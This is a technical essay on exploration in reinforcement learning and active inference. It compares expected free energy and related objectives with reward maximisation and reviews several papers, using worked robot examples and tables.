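Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, re-examine what "optimal" should mean for an agent that does not know its environment. They imagine a chain of $L$ states. In each state the agent can leave, for a reward of zero, or move right, for a small negative reward. The reward in the last state is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the agent learns which only by reaching it.

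Both options have an expected value of about zero, so soft Q-learning chooses each with a probability of about one half in every state. With 20 states, it needs about half a million episodes to reach the end. Taking each action with the correct probability that it is optimal in its state does not help. Moving right is optimal in every state if the reward at the end is +1 and in none if it is −1, so that probability is also one half throughout. The agent can therefore still move right three times and then leave, which is optimal in neither case.

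Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore use the posterior probability that the optimal policy visits a state and takes a given action there. If the optimal policy reaches the second state, the reward at the end must be +1, so an agent in the second state should continue with probability 1. It then reaches the end within two episodes on average. They prove that Thompson sampling draws its policies from exactly this posterior without computing it.

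Computing it directly is usually infeasible, so they approximate it with a method called VAPOR. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the probability of visiting state $s$ and taking action $a$, let $\bar r(s,a)$ be the agent's current estimate of the mean reward, and let $\sigma(s,a)$ measure its uncertainty about that mean. With known dynamics, VAPOR maximises

$$\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\Big[\bar r(s,a) + \sigma(s,a)\sqrt{-2\log \rho(s,a)}\Big].$$

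The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which makes the agent spread its choices over whatever it is unsure about. If $\sigma$ is zero everywhere, the agent maximises expected reward. In the problem with one unknown action, $\sigma$ is 2 for action 2 and zero for the others. VAPOR then takes action 2 with probability 44%, close to the true posterior of 50%, and action 1 otherwise. It never takes the actions that give a reward of 0.999, and its average regret is about 2.1 regardless of how many there are.

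In Levine's construction, the engineer could set the temperature of the entropy term freely. VAPOR has a separate temperature for each state and action, and the agent's uncertainty determines all of them. Because this leaves nothing to adjust, Tarbouriech and colleagues can prove a bound on regret. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps, expected regret grows no faster than $L\sqrt{SAT}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average loss per step goes to zero. This is within a factor of about $\sqrt{L}$ of the best possible for any algorithm. The proof assumes that the agent's prior is correct and that the unknown rewards and transitions are independent, which rules out learning about one state from another.

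On DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. For larger problems, Tarbouriech and colleagues developed VAPOR-lite, which estimates uncertainty with a group of neural networks and uses the estimates directly as temperatures. Across 57 Atari games, VAPOR-lite needed about half as many frames to match the best median score of the same agent without an entropy bonus, and about two-thirds as many to match that of an agent with a fixed entropy bonus. The regret bound also holds for VAPOR-lite, but only if its uncertainty estimates follow a particular schedule, which the networks do not guarantee.

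## Where active inference gets its drive to seek information

Like VAPOR, active inference gives an agent a bonus for exploring what it is unsure about. This bonus is part of expected free energy, but the step from the variational free energy of perception to expected free energy is much weaker than advocates of the theory suggest. They treat expected free energy as variational free energy applied to the future, and so count it as an advantage that nobody has to add the bonus by hand.

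### From perception to planning

For an observation $o$ and a hidden state $h$, one can write the variational free energy of a belief $Q(h)$ as

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q(h)}\big[\ln Q(h) - \ln P(o,h)\big].$$

A planning agent has to score an action $a$ before it knows what it will observe. Active inference therefore averages over the observations that the agent expects. It also replaces the model $P$ with a biased model $\tilde p$, in which the agent's preferred observations are probable, and replaces the belief $Q(h)$ with $Q(h \mid a)$, the agent's forecast before it observes anything. The result is the expected free energy:

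$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,h \mid a)}\big[\ln Q(h \mid a) - \ln \tilde p(o,h)\big].$$

The usual biased model multiplies a preference prior over observations by the agent's own posterior, $\tilde p(o,h) = \tilde p(o)\,Q(h \mid o,a)$. Substituting this and grouping the two terms that contain $Q$ gives

$$G(a) = -\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(h \mid o,a)\,\|\,Q(h \mid a)\big)\Big].$$

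The first term is the cross-entropy between expected and preferred observations, and minimising it alone would be the same as maximising expected utility. The second is the information gain, which has a minus sign, so an agent that minimises $G$ seeks information.

Suppose the hallway has two signs and the robot can look at one of them. The arrow on the working sign is right three times out of four, while a coin toss sets the arrow on the broken sign. The robot does not care which way an arrow points, so $\tilde p(o) = 1/2$ for each direction. Either sign shows each arrow half the time, so the cross-entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats for both. The information gain is 0.13 nats for the working sign (the 0.19 bits calculated earlier) and zero for the broken one. Expected free energy is therefore 0.56 nats for the working sign and 0.69 nats for the broken one.

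Active inference agents usually choose each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{-G}$, so this robot looks at the working sign 53% of the time, unless a further parameter makes its choices more decisive. The bonus does not depend on whether the robot can use what it learns, so it would be the same if both doors were locked.

### The free energy of the future

In 2015 Karl Friston and colleagues defended expected free energy, $G$, with a *reductio ad absurdum*. They argued that if an agent minimised free energy but did not expect its own plans to do so, it would choose plans that fail to minimise free energy, and so would not minimise free energy after all. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this argument requires a definition of the free energy of a future, and assumes without justification that $G$ is the right one.

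They set two requirements for such a definition. It should compare the agent's belief after an observation with the model, as variational free energy does, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. The quantity that meets both is what they call the free energy of the future (FEF):

$$\mathrm{FEF}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,h \mid a)}\big[\ln Q(h \mid o,a) - \ln \tilde p(o,h)\big],$$

$$G(a) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,h \mid a)}\big[\ln Q(h \mid a) - \ln \tilde p(o,h)\big].$$

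FEF and $G$ differ only in that FEF contains the belief after the observation where $G$ contains the forecast before it. Subtracting $G$ from FEF leaves the average of $\ln Q(h \mid o,a) - \ln Q(h \mid a)$, which is the information gain. So expected free energy is FEF minus the information gain, and Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore comes from how $G$ is defined.

They also argue that FEF discourages exploration. If the biased model is a likelihood times the forecast, $\tilde p(o,h) = \tilde p(o \mid h)\,Q(h \mid a)$, then

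$$\mathrm{FEF}(a) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o \mid h)\big] + \text{information gain}.$$

An agent that minimises this quantity tries to get what it wants while learning as little as possible. The term that discourages learning also appears in ordinary perception, where it keeps the agent from changing its beliefs more than the data require.

Whether the agent avoids information depends on where its preferences are. If they are in the likelihood, with $\tilde p(o \mid h) = 1/2$ for each arrow, the formula gives 0.82 for the working sign and 0.69 for the broken one. If they are in the prior $\tilde p(o)$, the likelihood changes too, and the information term cancels. An appendix to the paper shows that FEF then equals expected surprise plus the error in the agent's approximate posterior, so FEF is neutral about information for an agent that reasons exactly.

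| Objective | Preferences are in | Working sign | Broken sign | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEF | the likelihood | 0.82 | 0.69 | Avoids information |
| FEF | the prior | 0.69 | 0.69 | Indifferent |
| Expected free energy | the likelihood | 0.69 | 0.69 | Indifferent |
| Expected free energy | the prior | 0.56 | 0.69 | Seeks information |

Replacing FEF with expected free energy subtracts the information gain once, and moving the preferences from the likelihood to the prior subtracts it again. Millidge and colleagues find opposite signs because they compare the first row with the last. Their claim that FEF "actively discourages" exploration is too strong for the second row, but their objection requires only that FEF give an agent no reason to explore.

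Expected free energy also fails their second requirement. With an exact posterior it lies below the expected surprise (0.56 against 0.69), so lowering it does not limit how large the surprise can be, as lowering an upper bound would. Starting from the forecast instead of the posterior does not give $G$ as an upper bound without a further assumption. Millidge and colleagues show that this derivation gives the right expression inside the brackets, but averages it as if observations and hidden states were independent. For the working sign the average is 0.84 nats, which is the free energy of a robot that ignores the arrow. To turn this average into $G$, one must assume either that observations really are independent of hidden states or that they never change the agent's beliefs, and in both cases the agent has nothing to learn from observing.

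Millidge and colleagues accept that exploring may reduce surprise in the long run. But researchers usually give that same reason for adding an exploration bonus by hand, so it can't show that active inference's bonus came from variational inference.

### A divergence between two futures

Their alternative is to minimise the difference between the future that the agent predicts and the one it wants. They call this objective the free energy of the expected future (FEEF):

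$$\mathrm{FEEF}(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o,h \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde p(o,h)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(h \mid a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o \mid h)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big)\Big] - \text{information gain}.$$

After an observation, FEEF reduces to variational free energy, provided the agent cannot want the present to be different. An agent could therefore use one objective for both perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues write that agents minimising FEEF or $G$ will necessarily explore in the same way, because both contain the same information term.

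This does not follow, because the other term in FEEF also depends on how informative the observations are. If preferences are in the prior, the predicted and desired futures share the posterior $Q(h \mid o,a)$, which cancels:

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big).$$

Only the forecast of observations matters here, and the two signs show the same mix of arrows. Both therefore have a FEEF of zero, and the robot has no reason to prefer the working one. For the working sign, a penalty of 0.13 in the first term cancels the information gain of 0.13.

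A third sign has an arrow that is stuck pointing left. Its FEEF is 0.69, so the robot prefers the coin-toss arrow to the stuck one, although neither is informative. The extra term in FEEF rewards noise, though Millidge and colleagues describe it as a further incentive to explore. FEEF is the divergence objective discussed earlier, applied to observations, and it favours varied observations whether or not the variety carries information.

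They suspect that an optimal drive to explore requires a model of several connected time steps and of how the agent learns from one to the next. That fits the first hallway example, where the sign was valuable because the robot could choose a door after reading it.

### Goals as priors and goals as likelihoods

In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge and colleagues trace active inference's information bonus to its encoding of goals in a prior over observations, where control as inference encodes them in a likelihood. To isolate this difference, they construct a version of active inference with the reward in the likelihood $\tilde p(o \mid h)$. The information gain disappears, and the objective becomes the one that control as inference uses for MDPs (third row of the table).

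Bayes' rule explains the change. A biased model with goals in the prior contains $Q(h \mid o,a)$, and one with goals in the likelihood contains $Q(h \mid a)$. The average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second is the information gain. The robot's indifference between left and right arrows fits both models equally well, so an observer who knew only its preferences could not say whether it should seek information. But the two models predict different behaviour, so a theorist who chooses one in advance makes a prediction that could be wrong.

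Putting the reward in the likelihood replaces the description of the agent's sensors with the reward. Control as inference avoids this by adding a separate success variable. In a POMDP, its objective includes a penalty for ambiguity, the average noise in the observations given the hidden state. The penalty is 0.56 for the working sign and 0.69 for the broken one, so it also favours the working sign. But the penalty is zero for the stuck sign, because its arrow is perfectly predictable. Avoiding noise and seeking information lead to the same choice only in some problems.

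Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, regard the success variable as a device for turning any cost into a log-likelihood, and deny that it marks an important difference between the frameworks. They treat the agent's past measurements and the measurements it wants in future as a single sequence of observations. Up to the present, the observation model describes sensor noise, and inference estimates the state. After that, the model describes the cost, and the same inference chooses the controls. In a linear simulation with Gaussian noise, their program estimated the state for 50 steps under random controls, then switched to control and reproduced the solution of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard optimal controller.

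Imohiosen and colleagues unify estimation and control, but they fix the future observations at their desired values. The agent therefore never averages over what it might see, and no information gain appears. They show that control as inference is equivalent to a form of active inference without the drive to explore.

Gottwald and Braun show something similar for a version of active inference that multiplies the agent's model directly by a distribution over desired observations. They show that this version is control as inference, with the desired distribution as the probability of success. It comes from a 2018 paper by Sarah Schwöbel and colleagues. According to *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, the objective in that paper is equivalent to FEF. So the most direct extension of variational free energy into the future gives control as inference.

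Gottwald and Braun criticise the standard version of active inference for fitting the agent's beliefs to a reference that depends on those beliefs. In variational inference, the agent adjusts $Q$ to fit a fixed reference, its model together with the data. In active inference, the reference includes $e^{-G}$, and $G$ depends on $Q$, so the reference changes whenever the agent adjusts its beliefs. In their grid-world simulations, the agent could behave very differently depending on whether this dependence was taken into account. Most implementations ignore it. They first optimise beliefs about states for each plan, then hold those beliefs fixed and optimise the probabilities of the plans, which amounts to minimising two different free energies.

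Gottwald and Braun conclude that perception and action together do not form a single variational inference in this scheme. That seems right, and it matters for a theory that is meant to give both a single objective. It matters less to an engineer who only wants an agent that explores.

### Whether the published formulas agree

Papers on active inference write expected free energy in several ways and often treat them as interchangeable. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, compare four of them:

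| Formulation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Information gain and pragmatic value | $-\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde p(o)] - \text{information gain}$ |
| Risk over observations and ambiguity | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(o \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)) + \mathbb{E}[H(Q(o \mid h))]$ |
| Risk over states and ambiguity | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(h \mid a)\,\|\,\tilde p(h)) + \mathbb{E}[H(Q(o \mid h))]$ |
| Entropy and expected energy | $-H(Q(h \mid a)) - \mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde p(o,h)]$ |

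The top two are equal, and so are the bottom two, but the bottom two can be larger than the top two. The difference is the average KL divergence between what the agent would infer from an observation and what the desired distribution implies about the same observation.

These relations hold only if the desired distribution uses the agent's real sensors. The agent's preferences over observations must then be ones that some preferences over states would produce. In Champion and colleagues' example, a sensor reports which of two states holds and is right 60% of the time. An agent that wants the first reading with a probability of 80% would need to want the first state with a probability of 200% and the second with −100%. With this sensor, the agent can only want a reading with a probability between 40% and 60%. With perfect sensors, any preference is possible and all four formulations agree.

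Champion and colleagues leave open whether the two pairs can lead to different behaviour, but a small example shows that they can. A light is always on in room A, always off in room B, and on half the time in room C. A robot prefers to be in C with a probability of 90% and in each of the others with 5%, which implies that it prefers the light to be on half the time. It can either go to C or toss a coin to choose between A and B, and it picks the option with the lower score. If the score is risk over states plus ambiguity, going to C scores 0.80 and the coin toss 2.30, so the robot goes to C. If the score is risk over observations plus ambiguity, going to C scores 0.69 and the coin toss 0, because the toss produces the preferred mix of light and dark and the light in A and B is predictable. The robot then tosses the coin, although its preferences are the same.

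Risk over states has a published derivation, which assumes that the agent will reach its preferred states. Champion and colleagues find no rigorous justification for the other pair of formulations, which includes the one with the information gain. In 2023 Friston and colleagues identified conditions in which all four formulations agree, but these require nearly noiseless sensing, which leaves the agent no ambiguity to avoid. Champion and colleagues add that researchers now recognise variational and expected free energy as very different quantities, citing Friston's own recent work as an example.

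### Turning a bonus into a prior

A newer approach keeps variational free energy as the objective and changes the model until minimising it produces the desired exploration. This is always possible. Let $c(z)$ be any penalty on the variables $z$, and multiply the model $p(z)$ by $e^{-c(z)}$. The free energy becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(z) - \ln\big(p(z)\,e^{-c(z)}\big)\big] = F[q] + \mathbb{E}_q\big[c(z)\big].$$

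If the penalty $c(z)$ is fixed in advance, normalising $e^{-c(z)}$ into a probability distribution only adds a constant to the penalty. A bonus for reading signs, a penalty for reading them or a preference for turning left can all be written as priors this way. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with minimising variational free energy under some prior.

Information gain is also hard to encode in a prior because it depends on beliefs that the agent is still computing. To reproduce the robot's preference for the working sign, the prior must give that sign a weight of $e^{0.13} \approx 1.14$ and the broken one a weight of 1. The robot can't set these weights until it has worked out how much it would learn from each sign, so this prior, unlike an ordinary one, is partly an output of inference.

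Nuijten and colleagues call such terms epistemic priors, and they acknowledge the circularity. Their model has hidden states $h_t$ that change over time, such as the robot's position, and unknown parameters $\theta$ that do not, such as the charger's location. It uses three epistemic priors, whose effects on the free energy they calculate separately:

| Prior over | What it favours | Term added to the free energy |
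|---|---|---|
| Actions | Actions whose next state is hard to predict | $-H(h_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t)$ |
| States | States with predictable observations | $H(o_t \mid h_t, \theta)$ |
| Observations | Observations that change beliefs about $\theta$ | $H(o_t \mid h_t, \theta) - H(o_t \mid h_t)$ |

Each prior is the exponential of an entropy or a divergence. Taking its logarithm and averaging under $q$ produces the corresponding entropy term. Adding up the terms gives their entropy-correction theorem:

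$$F_{\text{with priors}}[q] = F[q] + \sum_t \Big[\,2H(o_t \mid h_t,\theta) - H(h_t \mid h_{t-1},a_t) - H(o_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The proof omits the constants that would make each prior sum to one. Omitting them would normally be harmless, but here they vary with $q$. The identity is therefore exact for unnormalised weights, which are not strictly probabilities.

The theorem gives the exact term that the priors add, so we can check which observations they favour. Suppose the robot knows its position and its forecasts match the true odds. The correction is $2 \times 0.56 - 0.69 = 0.43$ for the working sign and 0.69 for the broken one. The working sign's correction is lower, and therefore better, by 0.26. This is twice its information gain, because the information enters the objective both as a reduction in ambiguity and as "novelty", Nuijten and colleagues' term for information about $\theta$.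 For the stuck sign, however, both entropies are zero, so the correction is too. They describe the doubled term as favouring informative observations, but here it leads the robot to prefer the stuck sign, which gives no information.

To get policies from this objective, Nuijten and colleagues add the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. They handle the circularity by treating the conditional distributions in the correction terms as extra variables, which the algorithm updates along with the beliefs. Because the entropy terms have opposite signs, the algorithm minimises over some variables and maximises over others, and the usual convergence guarantees for belief propagation do not apply. The updates need damping, which they tuned for each environment. With damping, the updates typically settled within 150 iterations.

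### What the corrections do in practice

Nuijten and colleagues tested their algorithm on three grid worlds whose layout the agent does not know, with 1,000 episodes in each. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes that it detects with noisy sensors, and a scan makes all later readings almost perfect. RockSample has three rocks of unknown quality. The agent can check a rock from a distance, collect it for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan improves its readings for only one step.

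| Method | Frozen Lake (success) | RockSample (average reward) | Wumpus World (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation without corrections | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning and state-transition corrections | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method, without the novelty prior | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

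The earlier method recomputes the epistemic priors between rounds of inference and treats them as ordinary priors. It does well in Frozen Lake, where a scan permanently reduces ambiguity. It fails in RockSample, where a check gives a single reading and is useful only for what it reveals about a rock. The full method retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks, while the other four methods always went straight to the exit. Nuijten and colleagues attribute the difference to the full method's novelty prior and its joint treatment of beliefs and corrections. The earlier method lacks both, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes.

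The weaker methods also have a handicap largely unrelated to active inference. All the planners hold the agent's beliefs about the layout fixed while they plan, and their policies depend on the agent's state rather than on what it has observed. Checking a rock therefore cannot improve a later decision, so these planners need a bonus to do any checking. A planner that treated the belief state as the state would check without a bonus whenever checking improved its later choices enough. The experiments support the corrections as a remedy for planners with fixed beliefs, but they do not show that reward maximisers in general lack a reason to check.

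Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, separate the drive to seek information from the ability to use it. In their maze, the goal is in one of two places, and a cue reveals which. Reaching the right place earns 1 and the wrong one −1, while a safe exit pays 0.33. After visiting the cue, the agent resumes from a random position, so a fixed sequence of actions is of little use. They ran each method for 100 episodes:

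| Method | Visited the cue | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No epistemic priors or planning correction | 0% | 0% |
| Planning correction, no epistemic priors | 0% | 44% |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 98% |
| Epistemic priors, but planned actions cannot depend on future states | 100% | 1% |
| Standard expected free energy over fixed action sequences | 55% | 12% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 95% |

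Sophisticated inference is a form of active inference that searches a tree of possible observations and chooses a response to each. Its success rate was close to that achieved with epistemic priors, which supports Nuijten and de Vries's claim that tree search is not essential here. The fourth row shows that seeking information is not enough for success, because that agent went to the cue every time but could not plan to act on what it learned there.

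The comparison between the second and third rows is harder to interpret because both methods let later planned actions depend on the goal's location, even in plans that never visit the cue. An agent that expects to know the location has no reason to use a step to find it out. The epistemic priors may therefore be compensating for a mistaken assumption in the planner about what the agent will know.

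## When active inference and reward maximisation choose the same actions

An agent with an information bonus can still make the same choices as an agent that only maximises reward. Some advocates of active inference have gone further and claimed that a theory of behaviour can do without reward. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, argued that an agent can learn complicated behaviour by minimising variational free energy (expected free energy came later), with no notion of reward, value or utility. Their evidence was a simulation of the mountain car, a standard test problem in reinforcement learning.

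### Parking a car without a reward

The car starts in a valley and has to park on a hill. Its engine is too weak for the slope, so it must first back up the opposite hill to gain momentum. A reinforcement learner would normally estimate a value for each combination of position and velocity. Friston and colleagues instead started from a "desired density", a narrow bell-shaped distribution centred on the parking place. They added artificial forces to the valley and used an optimiser to adjust them until a drifting car would distribute its time roughly according to the desired density.

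The agent then spent 16 trials in this modified valley with its engine off. Random pushes knocked the car away from the parking place, the forces carried it back, and the agent learned to expect this motion. Friston and colleagues removed the forces and turned the engine on. The agent used the engine to produce the motion it expected, backing away, gathering speed and parking. An unexpected gust of wind had little effect.

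The agent never computed a value function or solved a Bellman equation, which is a real difference in method. But the optimiser had already solved the control problem when it shaped the training valley, and the agent only had to reproduce what it had passively experienced there. The desired density also served as a reward, and Friston and colleagues acknowledge that it "encodes an implicit cost-function". In a later version of the problem, *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* gives the agent a cost function directly, but still no value function. *What is value* assumes that the agent already knows the constraints of its world and only has to infer a solution.

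The 2009 paper also describes an agent that traces a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic looping path, because it has a prior expectation of following that path. Without the agent's actions, everything in its environment would come to rest. If a theorist may choose the expected path freely, the scheme can produce any motion that the agent's motors allow, and calling the path an expectation rather than a goal does not rule out any of those motions.

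A more common claim today is that active inference includes reward maximisation as a special case. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, review six frameworks and show which terms of the expected free energy each one keeps. Expected utility theory keeps only the expected log preference, with the logarithm of the preference prior as the utility. The algebra is correct, but it does not establish whether an agent that uses all the terms would act like one that uses only that term.

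### A choice with no future

The difference is easiest to see at the last step of a problem, when information can no longer help. Suppose a robot is about to be switched off and can press one of two buttons, each of which turns on a green or a red light. Its preference prior assigns a probability of 84% to green and 16% to red. Button X shows green about 80% of the time, at random. Button Y shows green if the charger was on the left and red if it was on the right, and the robot considers the two positions equally likely.

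| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0 | 0.693 |
| Sum, which is the expected free energy with its sign reversed | −0.5 | −0.307 |

A reward maximiser with log preferences as its reward presses X, because green has the higher reward and X shows green more often. The active inference agent presses Y and uses its last moment to learn where the charger was.

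Multiplying the log preferences by a number $\beta$ changes the scores to $-0.5\beta$ for X and $-\beta + 0.693$ for Y, omitting a constant that renormalising the preference prior adds to both. The agent therefore switches to X when $\beta$ exceeds $0.693/0.5 \approx 1.39$, where its preference prior assigns green a probability of about 91%. With $\beta = 2$, X scores −1.0 and Y scores −1.307, so active inference selects X, as reward maximisation does.

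Stronger preferences bring the agent into agreement with the reward maximiser, but making the agent more decisive does not. Its decisiveness depends on another parameter, usually called precision, which multiplies the whole expected free energy when the agent turns scores into choice probabilities. With a precision of 1 the agent presses Y, and so disagrees with the reward maximiser, 55% of the time. With a precision of 10 it does so 87% of the time.

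Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) generalise this in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They give each state a reward $R(s)$ and define the preference prior in the usual way, as $C_\beta(s) \propto e^{\beta R(s)}$.

In an MDP, the expected free energy of a sequence of actions $\vec a$ is the KL divergence between the states $\vec s$ that it leads to and the preferred ones:

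$$G(\vec a) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\vec s)\big] - H\big(Q(\vec s \mid \vec a)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

In a POMDP, expected free energy also includes the ambiguity of the observations. As $\beta$ grows, the reward term grows, but the entropy and ambiguity terms do not. In this zero-temperature limit, every action sequence that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. Da Costa and colleagues prove this for finite problems in which the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers hidden states exactly.

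The limit has to come after the minimisation. If it came first, the preferences would give zero probability to every state except the best ones. Any plan that might miss those states would then have infinite expected free energy, so the agent could not prefer a 1% risk of missing them to a 99% risk. The lemma uses the correct order, but the paper's informal summary obscures this because it describes preferences as lying entirely on reward-maximising trajectories.

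For a given problem with finitely many plans, finitely strong preferences are enough to make the two theories agree. In a one-step choice with $n$ hidden states, the information gain is at most $\ln n$. If the best option beats every other by at least $\delta$ in expected reward, the theories agree for any $\beta$ above $\ln n/\delta$. With 100 states and a gap of 0.01, this threshold is about 460. But no finite $\beta$ works for every problem, because the gap can be arbitrarily small.

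When several plans have the same expected reward, the remaining terms break the tie. In an MDP, the agent picks the plan with the highest entropy of future states, and in a POMDP it also avoids ambiguous observations. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open, which seems misleading. Suppose chargers A and B are equally good, and the robot can either walk to A or take a shuttle that goes to A or B at random. The tie-break favours the shuttle because its destination is uncertain, even though the robot can't choose that destination.

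### Looking further ahead

Beyond one step, the result depends on how the agent plans. In the standard scheme, the agent scores whole sequences of actions, fixed in advance. It weights each first action by the sum of $e^{-G}$ over all the sequences that begin with it, and picks the action with the largest weight. Da Costa and colleagues show that in the zero-temperature limit this procedure maximises reward for a horizon of one step, but not in general for longer ones.

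One reason is that the sum includes later actions that the agent would never take. Suppose one corridor leads to ten doors, one with a reward of 2 and nine with no reward, and another leads to ten doors that each have a reward of 1. The robot knows which door is which, so it should take the first corridor to get the reward of 2. But with $\beta = 1$, the first corridor has a weight of $e^2 + 9 \approx 16$ and the second $10e \approx 27$, so the robot takes the second. With $\beta = 3$, the weights are about 412 and 201, and it chooses correctly. The problem disappears as $\beta \to \infty$ because the best sequence comes to dominate the sum.

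The other problem remains, because the standard scheme still evaluates sequences of actions fixed in advance. For example, a robot can leave by an exit for a reward of 0.6, or take a lift that stops at random on one of two floors. Each floor has a charger that gives a reward of 1, but it is on the left on one floor and on the right on the other. The robot can see which floor it is on, so if it waits to see the floor before turning, taking the lift always earns it 1. A fixed sequence, such as "take the lift, then turn left", has an expected reward of only 0.5, so the standard scheme chooses the exit however large $\beta$ is. In a fully observed world where every action had a certain outcome, the robot would learn nothing along the way that it needed to respond to, and the standard scheme would maximise reward over any finite horizon as $\beta \to \infty$.

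Sophisticated inference, the recursive scheme mentioned earlier, solves this by working backwards from the last step:

$$G(a_t \mid s_t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)\,\|\,C_\beta(s_{t+1})\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[G(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\big],$$

where each later action is the one with the lowest $G$ in the state that the agent has reached by then. In the zero-temperature limit this becomes backward induction, the standard way to solve the Bellman equation over a finite horizon. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the recursive scheme then maximises reward for any finite horizon, including in POMDPs if inference is exact. Published versions of the scheme usually approximate the inference, so how close they come to the optimum depends on the quality of the approximation.

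The theorem excludes some behaviour, because it identifies a planner that cannot act optimally in the lift problem whatever its preferences. But it is a weak defence of active inference against reward maximisation, because the two theories choose the same actions when the agent's preferences encode the reward and are so strong that information and entropy only break ties.

### The same beliefs, different rewards and dynamics

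Reward maximisers also seek information when they can use it later, so the theories could agree more often than the button example suggests. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares them by writing both as belief MDPs, in which the state is the agent's belief.

For a reward maximiser, the reward of an action is its expected reward under the current belief $b$. The next belief depends on what the agent observes, and the agent takes this into account when it plans. The result is called the Bayes-optimal policy. The standard active inference agent adds the expected information gain to the reward, and it predicts its next belief without using any observation:

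$$R_{\text{EFE}}(b,a) = R(b,a) + \text{information gain}(b,a), \qquad b'(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The agent therefore plans as if it would never learn anything, although it receives a bonus for learning. It does update its beliefs when it acts.

The original hallway, with even odds on the doors, one sign that is right three times out of four and $\gamma = 0.9$, shows how these two departures interact. Reading the sign brings 0.13 nats of information. Opening a door also shows where the charger is, which brings another 0.69 nats for a robot at even odds and 0.56 for one that is 75% sure. (Turning the rewards into log probabilities would subtract a constant at every step. This changes no choice if time keeps running after the robot opens a door.)

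| Planner | Guess now | Read the sign, then guess |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, ignoring future updates | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Reward only, expecting updates (Bayes-optimal) | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Reward and information gain, ignoring future updates (standard active inference) | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Reward and information gain, expecting updates (sophisticated inference) | 1.19 | 1.31 |

The planner in the first row assigns no value to reading the sign, because it calculates as if it would learn nothing from it. In the third row, the information bonus makes up for this mistake, and the robot reads the sign, as it should. Wei's main idea is that the bonus stands in for the value of information that the planner has ignored.

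However, the correction fails if we multiply the rewards by more than about 1.23, because the standard agent then guesses immediately. With a multiplier of 10, it scores guessing at 5.69 and the sign at 5.25. Stronger preferences turn sophisticated inference into a reward maximiser, but they turn the standard scheme into the naive planner of the first row. For the standard scheme to behave well, the preferences must be strong enough to prevent pointless curiosity but weak enough for the bonus to make the correction, and in some problems no single setting may meet both conditions.

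Wei also derives a bound on regret, here the total discounted reward that a planner loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. Let $J^*$ be that policy's value, and $J_{\text{naive}}$ and $J_{\text{EFE}}$ the values of the naive planner and of standard active inference. Then

$$J^* - J_{\text{naive}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I,$$

$$J^* - J_{\text{EFE}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I - \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,I.$$

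$I$ is the average information gain per step under the Bayes-optimal policy, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. $C$ limits how much more often either planner can encounter a given situation than the Bayes-optimal policy does. $\varepsilon$ is how much worse the Bayes-optimal policy's actions look, on average, by the naive planner's estimates. The last term of the second bound is the improvement due to the information bonus.

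The proof needs three assumptions. On average along the Bayes-optimal path, a new observation must raise the expected reward by at least as much as it lowers the information still to be gained. The active inference agent's $\varepsilon$ must be no larger than the naive planner's. Every step must yield at least 2 nats of information under each of the policies.

The third assumption is very hard to satisfy. The hallway has only 0.69 nats of total uncertainty. Even a fixed hidden state with a million possible values has only 13.8 nats, enough to satisfy the assumption for six steps. The assumption can hold only if the hidden state keeps changing in ways the agent keeps discovering. Wei motivates the assumption partly on numerical grounds, since it lets the proof replace $\sqrt{2I}$ with $I$. Wei also remarks that in many environments the value of information soon falls to zero, after which the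 policies differ little.

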